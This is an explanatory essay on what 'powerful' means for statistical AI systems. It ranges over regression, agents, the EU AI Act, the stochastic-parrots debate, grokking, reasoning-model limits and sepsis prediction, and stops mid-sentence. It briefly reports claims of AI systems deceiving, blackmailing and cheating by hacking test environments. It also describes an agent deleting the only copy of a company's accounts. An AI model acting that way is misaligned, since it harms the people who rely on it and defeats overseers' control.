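# Are statistical AI systems powerful in the sense that matters for safety?

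## What do people mean when they call an AI system powerful?

A statistical AI system is a computer system that gets its behaviour from data rather than, like a conventional program, from rules that someone wrote. Such systems range from a short formula that estimates how likely a benefit claim is to be fraudulent to the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many people in industry, government and research call these systems powerful, while others in the same fields disagree.

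Much of that disagreement comes from the word "powerful". Someone who calls a system powerful may mean that it scores well on tests, that it can do many different tasks, that it works dependably, or that it can change things in the world. A system can have one of these properties without the others. A chess engine can beat every human player but do nothing else. Even a crude formula can cut off a family's income if an office uses it to decide who receives payments.

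### How a system learns from data

A benefit office could use logistic regression, a technique decades older than the current interest in AI, to estimate the probability that investigators would find fraud in a claim. Suppose the office has records of a million past claims, with twenty facts about each (declared income, household size, number of address changes and so on) and a note of whether investigators found fraud. An analyst chooses a formula that multiplies each fact x by a weight w, adds up the results, z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀, and turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The weights start at arbitrary values, so the first probabilities are worthless. A fitting procedure compares the probability for each past claim with what the investigators found, then shifts the weights slightly to reduce the total error. The analyst repeats this until the shifts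 become negligible.

The system learned the weight it gives to address changes from the records, without anyone writing a rule that people who move often are suspicious. If investigators used to check frequent movers more closely, the records will contain more detected fraud among them, and the weight will reflect the extra checking as well as the fraud.

*Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) calls this supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers, for example by labeling e-mails as spam or not spam. In self-supervised learning, the answers are already in the data. To train a language model this way, a developer hides the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, has the model assign a probability to every candidate, and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct token. A large language model has billions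 of weights instead of twenty-one, and developers repeat this step over trillions of tokens. Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of answers. The system tries different actions, and training makes the ones that led to reward more likely. This is one way to train a robot arm to grasp objects. Language model developers commonly combine these methods, starting with text prediction and then training on human ratings and on tasks with checkable results.

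### Narrow models, general-purpose models and agents

A narrow model, such as the benefit formula, a chess engine or a program that reads mammograms, does one job. A general-purpose model does many, and the user picks the job by giving it instructions. The same language model can translate a letter, summarise a contract and write a short program with no change to its weights.

An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can take a series of actions. The model still produces text, and software around it, called a harness, scans that text for commands in an agreed format, such as an instruction to open a file. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This repeats until the output marks the task as finished or someone stops it. What an agent can do therefore depends on its developers, who determine how good the model is at producing a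 sensible next command, and on its deployers, who decide which commands the harness will run, on which files and with whose password. An agent's access and authority are the tools, data and permissions it has, together with the decisions that people let it make.

### Scores, generality, reliability and power

Test scores are the easiest evidence to get. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the model reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that this shows very little about the ability to practise law, because the exam emphasises subject knowledge, which language models retrieve well, and gives little weight to professional skills that are hard to test in a standardised exam. Their objection concerns construct validity, which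 is how well a test measures what people say it measures. A score shows only how a system performed on particular tasks under particular conditions, so any broader claim needs further evidence.

Each rung of Narayanan and Kapoor's "ladder of generality" reduces the effort a programmer needs to get a computer to do a new task, and enlarges the set of tasks within reach for a given effort. With an ordinary programmable computer, someone has to work out the logic of every new task. With machine learning, the programmer supplies training examples instead. With a large language model, even the examples are often unnecessary, and building a translation application has become almost trivial. The ladder measures the labour saved, but not how well the computer does the task or what happens when it gets it wrong. The effort saved on the model may also be needed elsewhere. Social media recommendation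 systems, for example, run on increasingly general models and still need on the order of a million lines of hand-written code around them.

The word "general" is also ambiguous. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) notes that researchers may call a system general because it works on data that its developers held back from training. They may also mean that one algorithm can learn from many kinds of data, although each system it produces remains specialised. Or they may want a learner as flexible as a person. Bender regards this last ambition as far more problematic, because researchers have often treated the size of a dataset or a variety of subtasks as proof of such flexibility.

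Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average. Two systems may each succeed nine times in ten. If one always fails on the same recognisable type of case, an operator can send those cases to a person, but if the other fails at random, the operator has to check everything. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "capability-reliability gap", which they named in 2025 as a major barrier to useful agents. In one of their examples, AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. In another, self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how far engineers could scale up each round. Finding out how far agents have since closed the gap requires repeated measurement.

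Narayanan and Kapoor want to reserve the word "power" for the remaining sense, the ability to modify one's environment. Capability is what a system can do under stated conditions when someone directs it to. Their argument for separating the two starts from human history. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but knowledge, tools and technology have made them able to alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that intelligence is the wrong thing to measure when the question is about effects.

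The distinction between capability and power affects how people try to prevent a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared route to catastrophe as two steps, in which rising capability gives AI systems more power and more power then leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, but hope to block the first step with measures that engineers already know from other fields. "Least privilege", a rule from computer security, gives each user or program only the access that its task requires. Fail-safes return a malfunctioning system to a safe state, and designers can make consequential actions reversible. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think that nobody can stop a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they work on the second step, trying to make sure that a powerful system would not act against human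 interests.

### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave one of the best-known definitions of "powerful AI" in 2024 and repeated it in full in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and has every interface available to a remote worker, including internet access and control of a mouse and keyboard. It can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks autonomously, asking for clarification where necessary. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it might be one to two years away, but possibly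 considerably further.

Much of this list describes the model's circumstances rather than the model itself. Skill across many fields is a property of the model, combining capability with generality. Internet access and a connection to the laboratory depend on whoever provides them, and running millions of copies requires a company willing to devote its hardware to the task. Reliability is only implied by the comparison with a smart employee who can be left alone for a week. A model with all the skill on the list but no connections would have little power in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, while a far weaker model with broad permissions could do a lot of damage.

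Amodei anticipates part of this reply. He calls the lack of a body the best available counterargument, and answers that such systems could take control of existing robotic infrastructure and that people already carry out plenty of actions for others they have never met. He treats power as something a capable enough system can obtain, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as something people hand over and can withhold. Capability and access also interact, because the better an agent becomes at office work, the more reason its owner has to give it access. Part of the dispute is empirical, since it depends on how readily deployers extend access and how often systems gain access that nobody intended to grant.

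The table rates three systems on each property. The ratings are rough judgements about typical examples.

| Property | Regression that scores benefit claims | Chess engine | Language-model agent with access to a company's files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test scores | Moderate: ranks claims better than chance | Far above the best human players | High on many exams and coding tests |
| Generality | None | None | Wide |
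| Reliability | The same claim always gets the same score, but accuracy can fall when claimants or rules change | Very high within the game | Uneven: the same request may succeed once and fail the next time |
| Power | High if a score stops payment automatically, lower if a caseworker decides | Almost none | Modest if it can only read, high if it can delete files, send messages or run code |

The entry for the regression in the last row can change from low to high even if none of its weights change, because a manager can simply decide that scores above 0.8 suspend payment. Such arrangements are common in decisions about people. Narayanan and Kapoor, with colleagues, compiled about 50 applications in which organisations used predictions to make decisions about individuals, including in criminal risk, insurance and child maltreatment. Narayanan and Kapoor report that most of these applications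 used an old, simple method, usually a regression on a small set of hand-picked facts, so the systems' authority did not come from technical sophistication.

### How European law draws the lines

The AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, as summarised in the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). The Act has to define both risk and capability, and it shows how hard they are to define in a legal text.

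The EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude spreadsheets and databases that only follow fixed instructions, software that only describes data statistically, such as a sales dashboard, and very simple predictors, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. They also exclude traditional chess programs. These programs use minimax, a method that looks ahead on the assumption that each side will choose its best move, and they score positions by a fixed formula. A chess program that learned by self-play would presumably qualify as an AI system, because the Commission includes reinforcement learning among AI techniques.

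The benefit formula is harder to classify. The European Commission's guidelines exclude from the definition of AI systems used to improve mathematical optimisation, or to speed up and approximate well-established methods "such as linear or logistic regression", because these systems do not go beyond basic data processing. Many years of established use is one sign that a system belongs in this group. On a broad reading, the passage excludes any logistic regression, but its examples, which include faster weather simulation and the sharing of satellite bandwidth, suggest a much narrower exclusion. The guidelines also give fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as an example of AI, so a regression that scores people for fraud could be classified either way.

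Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal commentary on the February 2025 draft, found no obvious logic behind the examples, though it expected organisations to welcome the suggestion that regression might be exempt. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, from the civil-liberties group ICCL, is harsher. It objects to the passage that excludes a system "due to its performance" whenever a basic statistical rule could match it. The objection has force, because a system that performs no better than an average can still determine whether someone gets paid. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the definition means.

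The boundary matters because the Act's duties apply only to software that meets the definition. They will not apply to a formula outside it, however much depends on the formula's output. The most demanding duties, which cover high-risk uses such as employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, were due in August 2026. An amending law has moved them to December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

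The law classifies general-purpose models partly by the amount of computation used to train them. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). This presumption places the model in the class with "systemic risk". Developers of models in this class must evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower indicative threshold, 10^23 operations, for deciding whether a model that generates language, or makes images or video from text, is general-purpose.

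A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per weight per token. Training a model with a billion weights on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^23 operations, and training one with a hundred billion weights on the same text takes about 10^25. The benefit formula has 21 weights and a million records. Assuming a hundred passes over those records, training it takes around 10^10 operations, roughly a million billion times fewer than the figure in the Act.

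### What training compute can and cannot stand in for

Training compute is useful as a legal trigger because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number, and developers can estimate it without testing the model's capabilities. Other things being equal, more compute also tends to go with broader and better performance. The European Commission nevertheless calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". By its account, a model trained only to play chess or only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 operations, ten times the indicative threshold. Better algorithms also weaken the link between compute and capability, since they achieve the same ability with less compute. *Recital 111* of the Act accordingly treats its compute threshold as a starting figure for regulators to adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks.

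According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the compute threshold, or after it becomes clear that it will, but may argue that the model lacks the capabilities in question. The Commission may also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Compute thus serves as an initial filter for deciding which models to examine more closely.

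The amount of computation used to train a model does not measure its reliability, because a model trained with an enormous amount can still give different answers to the same question on different days. It also does not measure what the model has access to. The total is fixed when training ends, so it is the same whether the model drafts birthday messages or controls a payment system.

### Who disagrees, and about what

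The dispute over the word "powerful" became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. According to the letter, reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the letter cited, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

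Mitchell, Bender and Timnit Gebru were part of the team that wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a critique of large language models. In a reply published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), the team argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what automated systems can do and attributes agency to them, when the people who build them are accountable. They pointed to harms already under way: exploited workers and mass appropriation of data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few companies. In this sense, "power" belongs to corporations, which gain it through the technology. A few days later, in Marketplace's *Do we have an AI hype problem?* (2023), Bender said that warnings about world-ending systems also help sell the technology, because they imply that the company has made something extraordinary. She recommended replacing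 the term "AI" with "SALAMI", an acronym coined by Stefano Quintarelli, which is less likely to make people ask whether the systems have feelings.

In a 2026 article, Bender extends the objection to the label "artificial intelligence". She argues that the label has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It groups protein-structure prediction, face matching, chess programs and chatbots together, which lets sellers of one product benefit from the credibility of another. The fluency of chatbots adds to the effect, because readers make sense of text by imagining a mind behind it. She also cites Deborah Raji and colleagues, who surveyed documented failures and found that both ethical studies and regulation mostly assume that AI products work as claimed, though the evidence often does not support this.

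The advice to name the particular system is sound, and the table above depends on it. Bender's claim that the systems under the label are all purpose-built is weaker. It fits a protein model and a chess engine, but fits poorly with a language model that translates, writes software and answers legal questions from the same set of weights. Bender answers that such a model does only one thing, modelling which words tend to follow which, and that observers read the rest into it. Whether that description limits what the model can do is a separate dispute.

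Narayanan and Kapoor share much of this scepticism about benchmarks and the word "intelligence". But they keep the term AI and expect the technology to transform economies over decades, as electricity did. Bender asks whether a product does what its seller claims, while Narayanan and Kapoor ask how quickly organisations can adopt the technology and who stays in control.

Heidy Khlaaf, for one, a safety engineer, argues that AI in critical uses should meet the same standards of evidence as other safety-critical equipment. Impressive capability matters little to engineers in this tradition until someone has specified the use, worked out how the whole system can fail, and shown that the remaining risk is tolerable.

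Other researchers and developers hold that current systems are already dangerous, or close to it. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023. He cited ample evidence that AI systems are unpredictable and hard to control, including cases of deception, blackmail and cheating by hacking software environments. He said Anthropic's own models had misbehaved in these ways during testing. He also wrote that much stronger government action would require better evidence of imminent, concrete danger than existed at the time. Bender's remark about salesmanship applies to Amodei, since he is the chief executive of a company that sells the technology. That is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't settle whether he is right.

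### Two routes to harm

Hardly anyone in these camps thinks present systems are harmless, but the camps disagree about how the harm comes about. A system can cause harm by succeeding at its task, as when a model helps a criminal find a real flaw in a hospital's network, or face-matching software correctly identifies every person at a protest for a government that means to arrest them. It can also cause harm by failing at something important, as when a fraud score flags honest claimants and their payments stop, or an agent told to tidy a folder deletes the only copy of the accounts.

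A single system can be accurate in one sense but not in another. Bender draws on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's account of algorithmic warfare, in which military officials conflate hitting a chosen target with choosing the right one. A weapon that hits its targets precisely will still kill the wrong person if the system that selects them chooses badly.

The two routes call for different evidence. To rule out harm through success, testers need to know the most a system can do, so they have to work hard at elicitation, which means drawing out its best performance with good prompts, tools and further training. A single success may be enough to worry about, and a poor score is weak evidence if they put little effort into elicitation. To rule out harm through failure, they need to know how the system behaves in ordinary use, with the people and in the place where it will operate, and how bad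 its worst errors are. Its best result is nearly irrelevant for this purpose. If an agent completes 30 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, a security officer may reasonably find it too capable to release, even though a company may reasonably find it too weak to guard its network.

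## Does learning from statistics limit what a system can do?

Bender describes a language model as a system that only models sequences of words, and this is accurate for the first stage of training. Whether it also limits what the system can do depends on what the later stages reward and what computations the model learns.

### Training on the next token

Next-token training raises the probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next. It does this by reducing the loss, which is −log p (using natural logarithms) when the model gives that token probability p. For example, if a model has received "The cat is on the" and gives the next token, "mat", a probability of 0.02, the loss is 3.9. At a probability of 0.5 the loss would be 0.7, and at 1 it would be zero. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens spreads its probability roughly evenly, so its loss is about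 10.8.

The probability of a whole text is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, as *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) sets out. The losses therefore add up to minus the log of that probability, and training makes the texts in the collection as probable as it can. The formula has no term for truth, and the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2024) note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that this kind of training gives a model no built-in preference for true or useful statements.

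The formula also doesn't specify how the model computes its probabilities. Suppose the training text contains "17 × 24 = 408". The model can lower its loss on "408" by storing that string or by learning a working procedure for multiplication. Only the procedure helps with other products, including ones that appear nowhere in the text. Most of the dispute about statistical learning is about how often training produces general procedures like this one.

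### Training on checked answers

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first of the "reasoning models", which go through a further stage of training and write out long working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. During this training, a program checks each answer, for instance by comparing it with a known number or running the model's code against tests, and correct answers are rewarded. Companies keep their exact methods secret, but in a simple version the model attempts the same problem eight times, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If two attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so training makes the tokens in the two successful attempts more likely (with a weight of 0.75) and those in the six failures less likely (with a weight of 0.25).

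*A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* treats a chess move as a token and a chess game as a sentence. A model trained to predict the next move in a million club games will learn to play like a club player, blunders included, because the correct prediction is whatever move the player made. If the model is rewarded for winning instead, training favours winning moves, whether or not anyone in the records played them. Similarly, training on checked answers can favour lines of working that nobody wrote down.

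Training by reward requires a way to check answers, though. Answers in mathematics and programming are easy to check, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that reasoning models have improved steadily in these "verifiable domains". There is no comparable test of whether a piece of legal advice was wise. And if only the final answer is checked, a model can be rewarded when faulty reasoning happens to produce the right answer.

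### The stochastic parrots argument

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* described a language model as a system that stitches linguistic forms together from information about how they combine, "without any reference to meaning". Bender (2024), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of ‘AI’*, gives the reasoning behind that phrase. Laid out as an argument, it runs:

1. Language pairs forms, such as strings of letters, with meanings.
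2. A language model's training data contains only the forms.
3. A model cannot learn what is not in its training data.
4. So a language model does not learn meaning, and readers supply the sense they find in its output.

In 2026 Bender also argued that when developers claim a model has a capability such as reasoning, they are extrapolating from its performance on a finite set of test questions. She holds that such claims are unsupported without a theory of how the system, as built, produces right answers more often than chance.

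Neither version states a limit on what a system can do. To reach one, the argument needs a further premise, that some task of interest is impossible for a system that only models word forms. People often take this premise for granted. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a preprint that disputes predictions of catastrophe, calls current models "narrow, statistically trained artefacts" that lack the properties such predictions require. The preprint does offer other evidence, for example that no model had by then improved itself without people directing the work. But the fact that a system was statistically trained does not by itself show what it cannot do.

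Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for concluding that a system lacks an ability just because its workings can be described in simple terms. Someone could describe a piano as hammers hitting strings and conclude that it cannot produce harmony, or describe a brain as firing neurons and conclude that it cannot think. Both descriptions are true, but neither conclusion follows unless someone also shows that such a system cannot do these things. Millière and Buckner start from the hypothesis that a language model is a "Blockhead", named after the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up stored replies. They then ask what evidence would refute this hypothesis. They take it seriously because large networks can memorise millions of examples with random labels, where there is no pattern to learn.

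Bender's demand for a theory is reasonable when someone extrapolates from test questions to new cases. It applies equally to extrapolating from failures, since a wrong answer on a finite test doesn't prove a general inability either. It matters much less for claims about what a model has already done. If a model writes a program that breaks into a server, the break-in happened whether or not anyone can explain how the model produced the code.

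### A small network that learned to add

Premise 3 can be tested in a network small enough to reverse-engineer. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (a tiny version of the kind of network behind chatbots) to add modulo 113. This is like arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 wraps round from 150 to 37. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing.

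At first the network behaved like a Blockhead. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues examined the trained network's weights and worked out how it gets its answers. It turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds the angles. On the simplest such circle, one unit is 360/113 degrees, or about 3.19. The number 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3. Their sum is 477.9 degrees, a full turn plus 117.9 degrees, which is the position of 37. The network stores sines and cosines instead of angles, so it adds them with the trigonometric identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. For each candidate answer c, it then computes cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle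 of one unit. This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

With only that circle, 36 and 38 would score 0.998, barely below the score of 1 for the right answer, 37. The network uses five circles and adds up their scores. On these circles, one unit is a turn 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5, while 36 and 38 each score about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing frequencies from the network's calculations. Removing the five key frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance. Removing the other 95 per cent improved it slightly, which would be odd if the network relied on memorised pairs.

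The training data contained only sums and their answers, with no trigonometry, yet the network learned a procedure that also works for sums outside the data. If "what is not in the training data" includes general procedures, premise 3 is false. Bender can keep a narrower version of it, because nothing here suggests that the network grasps what numbers are for, and it can add correctly without doing so. She also asks for a theory of how the system as built produces its answers, and researchers have supplied one for this one network.

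It is less clear how far the case extends. In the second part of their paper, Millière and Buckner treat it as evidence against the view that language models are giant lookup tables, but warn that toy models differ from large ones in data, size and design. The researchers also used weight decay, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero during training, and their networks did not grok without some such penalty. So the same design and data can produce either a lookup table or an algorithm, depending on a training setting, and "it learns from statistics" is true of both.

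Li and colleagues studied a case a step closer to language by training a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or the board. They could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. That alone is little evidence that the network represents the board. Millière and Buckner note that one could in principle use the ripples in a pond to work out which block letters someone had thrown in, though the pond represents nothing. For stronger evidence, Li and colleagues altered the activity to match a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit it. In 2024, Millière and Buckner considered such evidence badly lacking for the most capable language models, partly because their developers do not release the weights.

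### Errors that follow the probability of the text

Next-token training does affect how well systems perform, in ways that researchers predicted before testing for them. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. One such task is decoding a shift cipher, in which each letter has been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet and must be moved back. The steps are the same whether the message is a common sentence or a string of unrelated words.

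GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable word sequence and 13 per cent when it was an improbable one. When it had to reverse a list of words, it was right 97 and 53 per cent of the time, respectively. GPT-4 also did better on common tasks than on rare ones. It correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a cipher with a shift of 13, which is over a hundred times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

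Bayes' rule helps explain the pattern. The probability of an answer given the input is proportional to how well the answer accounts for the input, multiplied by how probable the answer was beforehand. In a cipher, only one answer accounts for the input, so how probable it was beforehand should make no difference. But if the network decodes only approximately, several answers remain possible, and it tends to produce the one that was most probable beforehand.

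Training on checked answers reduces these effects but does not remove them, at least in the first model trained this way. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version of o1. On the cipher, accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. Both figures were much higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them was no smaller. The penalty for rare tasks had almost disappeared. o1 scored 99.9 per cent when forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, compared with 100 per cent when using the first.

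The scores were that close partly because the questions were easy. When McCoy and colleagues made a sorting task harder by using words that all started with the same letter, o1 again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also wrote far more working for the unusual acronyms than for the ordinary ones, so the rare task took more effort even where the scores matched. These results are from 2024, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect is in current models.

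### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported a different kind of limit after testing reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N discs takes 2^N − 1 moves, so eight discs need 255 and fifteen need 32,767. The models solved small towers, but their accuracy collapsed at seven or eight discs. Past that point, they also wrote less working as the puzzles got harder.

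Two replies criticized the test. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), some of the starting positions given to the models had no solution, so the models could not have solved them. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected to making the models write out every move. In its own preliminary test, several of the same models were very accurate when asked instead for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen discs. The comment also points out that a long solution is not necessarily hard to find, since choosing the next move in the Tower of Hanoi is trivial, while finding the shortest solution to some puzzles that take far fewer moves is a hard computational problem.

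*The Illusion of Thinking* answers the suspicion that the models simply ran out of room. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, well within the space available. This doesn't show that the models lacked the method. If a model knows the rule but slips about once in 40 moves, independently each time, its chance of getting all 255 moves right is (39/40)^255, or roughly one in 640. Even with one slip in ten thousand moves, it would complete the fifteen-disc puzzle less than 4 per cent of the time. Real slips are probably not independent, but the arithmetic shows how a modest error rate can look like a sudden collapse.

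The models could state the algorithm but could not reliably carry it out step by step themselves. A harness that runs the algorithm as a program solves the problem for this puzzle, so the collapse can't be counted on as a safety barrier. Without such a harness, the models are still unreliable. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory found similar failures, told Quanta Magazine that people need a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whatever they call the process.

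Newer models may do better unaided. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that the Apple results came from a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He works for the company that makes them and gave no figures in the article, and he said it would be interesting to revisit the results. The critics Quanta interviewed agreed that failures found in older or smaller models may not carry over to the latest ones.

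### What the written working shows

Several experiments suggest that a model's chain of thought often doesn't show how the model reached its result, so reading it may not answer Bender's question. A group at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could replace readable working. In 2025 Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced correct working with wrong or irrelevant text, and performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley estimated that 30 to 60 per cent of the steps written by open models had minimal effect on the answer.

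These experiments change something and observe the result, so they are better evidence about mechanism than a plausible-looking transcript. They count against the view that reasoning models reason in the words they print, but they don't show that nothing systematic happens inside. The addition network, for example, follows an exact procedure without printing any intermediate steps.

Kambhampati hypothesizes that the models perform "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching, and that writing out their working helps by making a useful continuation more likely. He offers this as an explanation of how the models get their results and does not infer that the results are poor. He considers the question open.

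### Mathematics in 2026

Unsolved mathematical problems are a hard test for the retrieval view, because a system can't retrieve a solution that nobody has found. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Kambhampati accepts the achievement and says "we are in wondrous times."

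A mathematician can check a proof line by line without knowing who or what wrote it, so doubts about the model's inner workings don't weaken the theorem. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's account of how the model found the proof in the same way. Bubeck told Quanta that the model worked through its own chain of thought, reasoning as a human would, without software to check its steps, and that the company had released that chain of thought for anyone to read. According to the magazine, however, OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another of its models. One solved problem also doesn't show how often the model succeeds.

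Retrieval could explain some other results better than others. Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems. A rediscovered solution may have been in the training data in some form, but an improvement has to add something new. Gold medals at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad fall between these two cases, because the questions are new each year but draw on familiar techniques.

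Some systems use conventional software to check the model's output. DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus uses Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by formal rules. The statistical model can be wrong most of the time and the system will still output valid proofs, provided people have translated the problem into Lean's language correctly. The model's errors waste computing time. Few other uses of AI have such a reliable checker.

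These results refute one version of the limiting argument, that a model can only repeat what people have already written. They don't refute Kambhampati's version, since a new proof could come from combining retrieved pieces until they fit. But if approximate retrieval can settle a question that had been open for decades, knowing that a model works by retrieval no longer shows what it can't do. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute compares the models with AlphaFold, which is useful even though it predicts the shapes of proteins through statistical associations that nobody understands. She also wants to know whether an answer is right for the right reason, because people will rely on these systems in fields where they can't check each answer.

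### Predicting errors without predicting a ceiling

In such fields, knowing how a system was trained helps testers decide where to look for failures. They can test unusual versions of common tasks, right answers that look odd as text, and long procedures in which every step must be exact. More caution is also warranted where no automatic checker could have supplied rewards. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to copy prescriptions into a database, and a doctor has deliberately ordered a rare dose. If the model misreads the prescription, its training makes it likely to err towards the usual dose. The error would be hard to notice because the wrong entry would look more normal than the right one. A test on a thousand typical prescriptions could miss this problem, so the hospital should test rare doses separately.

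We can't work out a comparable upper limit from the training method. The weaknesses described here changed when developers added rewards for correct answers, or when testers let a model write a program instead of listing moves. Some may be permanent, but we can't identify which ones from the fact that a model is trained to predict the next word. A security team that wanted to know whether a model could find a flaw in its network would have to test the model on that network.

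## How well do narrow predictive models work once they are deployed?

Hospitals, courts and benefit offices used narrow models long before language models existed. Narrow models are easier to judge than language models because each does one job, and researchers can count how often it gets it right. Their accuracy varies widely, even between models that work in much the same way.

### From a formula to an alert

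Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. Suppose a hospital wants a warning system for it with three inputs: t, the patient's temperature in degrees above 37 °C; h, the heart rate in beats per minute above 80; and a, which is 1 if a doctor has ordered antibiotics and 0 if not. A logistic regression fitted to old records might give z = −5 + 0.8t + 0.03h + 2a (these weights are invented). The probability of sepsis is then p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), as in the benefit formula. If no antibiotics have been ordered, a patient with a temperature of 37 °C and a pulse of 80 has a z of −5 and a probability of 0.7 per cent. With a temperature of 39.5 °C and a pulse of 120, z is −1.8 and the probability is 14 per cent.

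Nurses need to know when to act on a patient's predicted probability of sepsis, so the hospital picks a threshold, say 10 per cent, and the computer sends an alert whenever the probability passes it. A lower threshold catches more of the patients who have sepsis but also produces more false alarms.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, give real figures for a much larger model with 66 inputs. It ran silently in three hospitals around Boston in 2024, so no doctor saw its scores. Of 31,951 hospital stays, 1,049 (3.3 per cent) involved sepsis. At the threshold that the developer recommends for a first evaluation, the model flagged 62 per cent of the stays with sepsis and stayed quiet in 87.6 per cent of the others. In round numbers, that gives:

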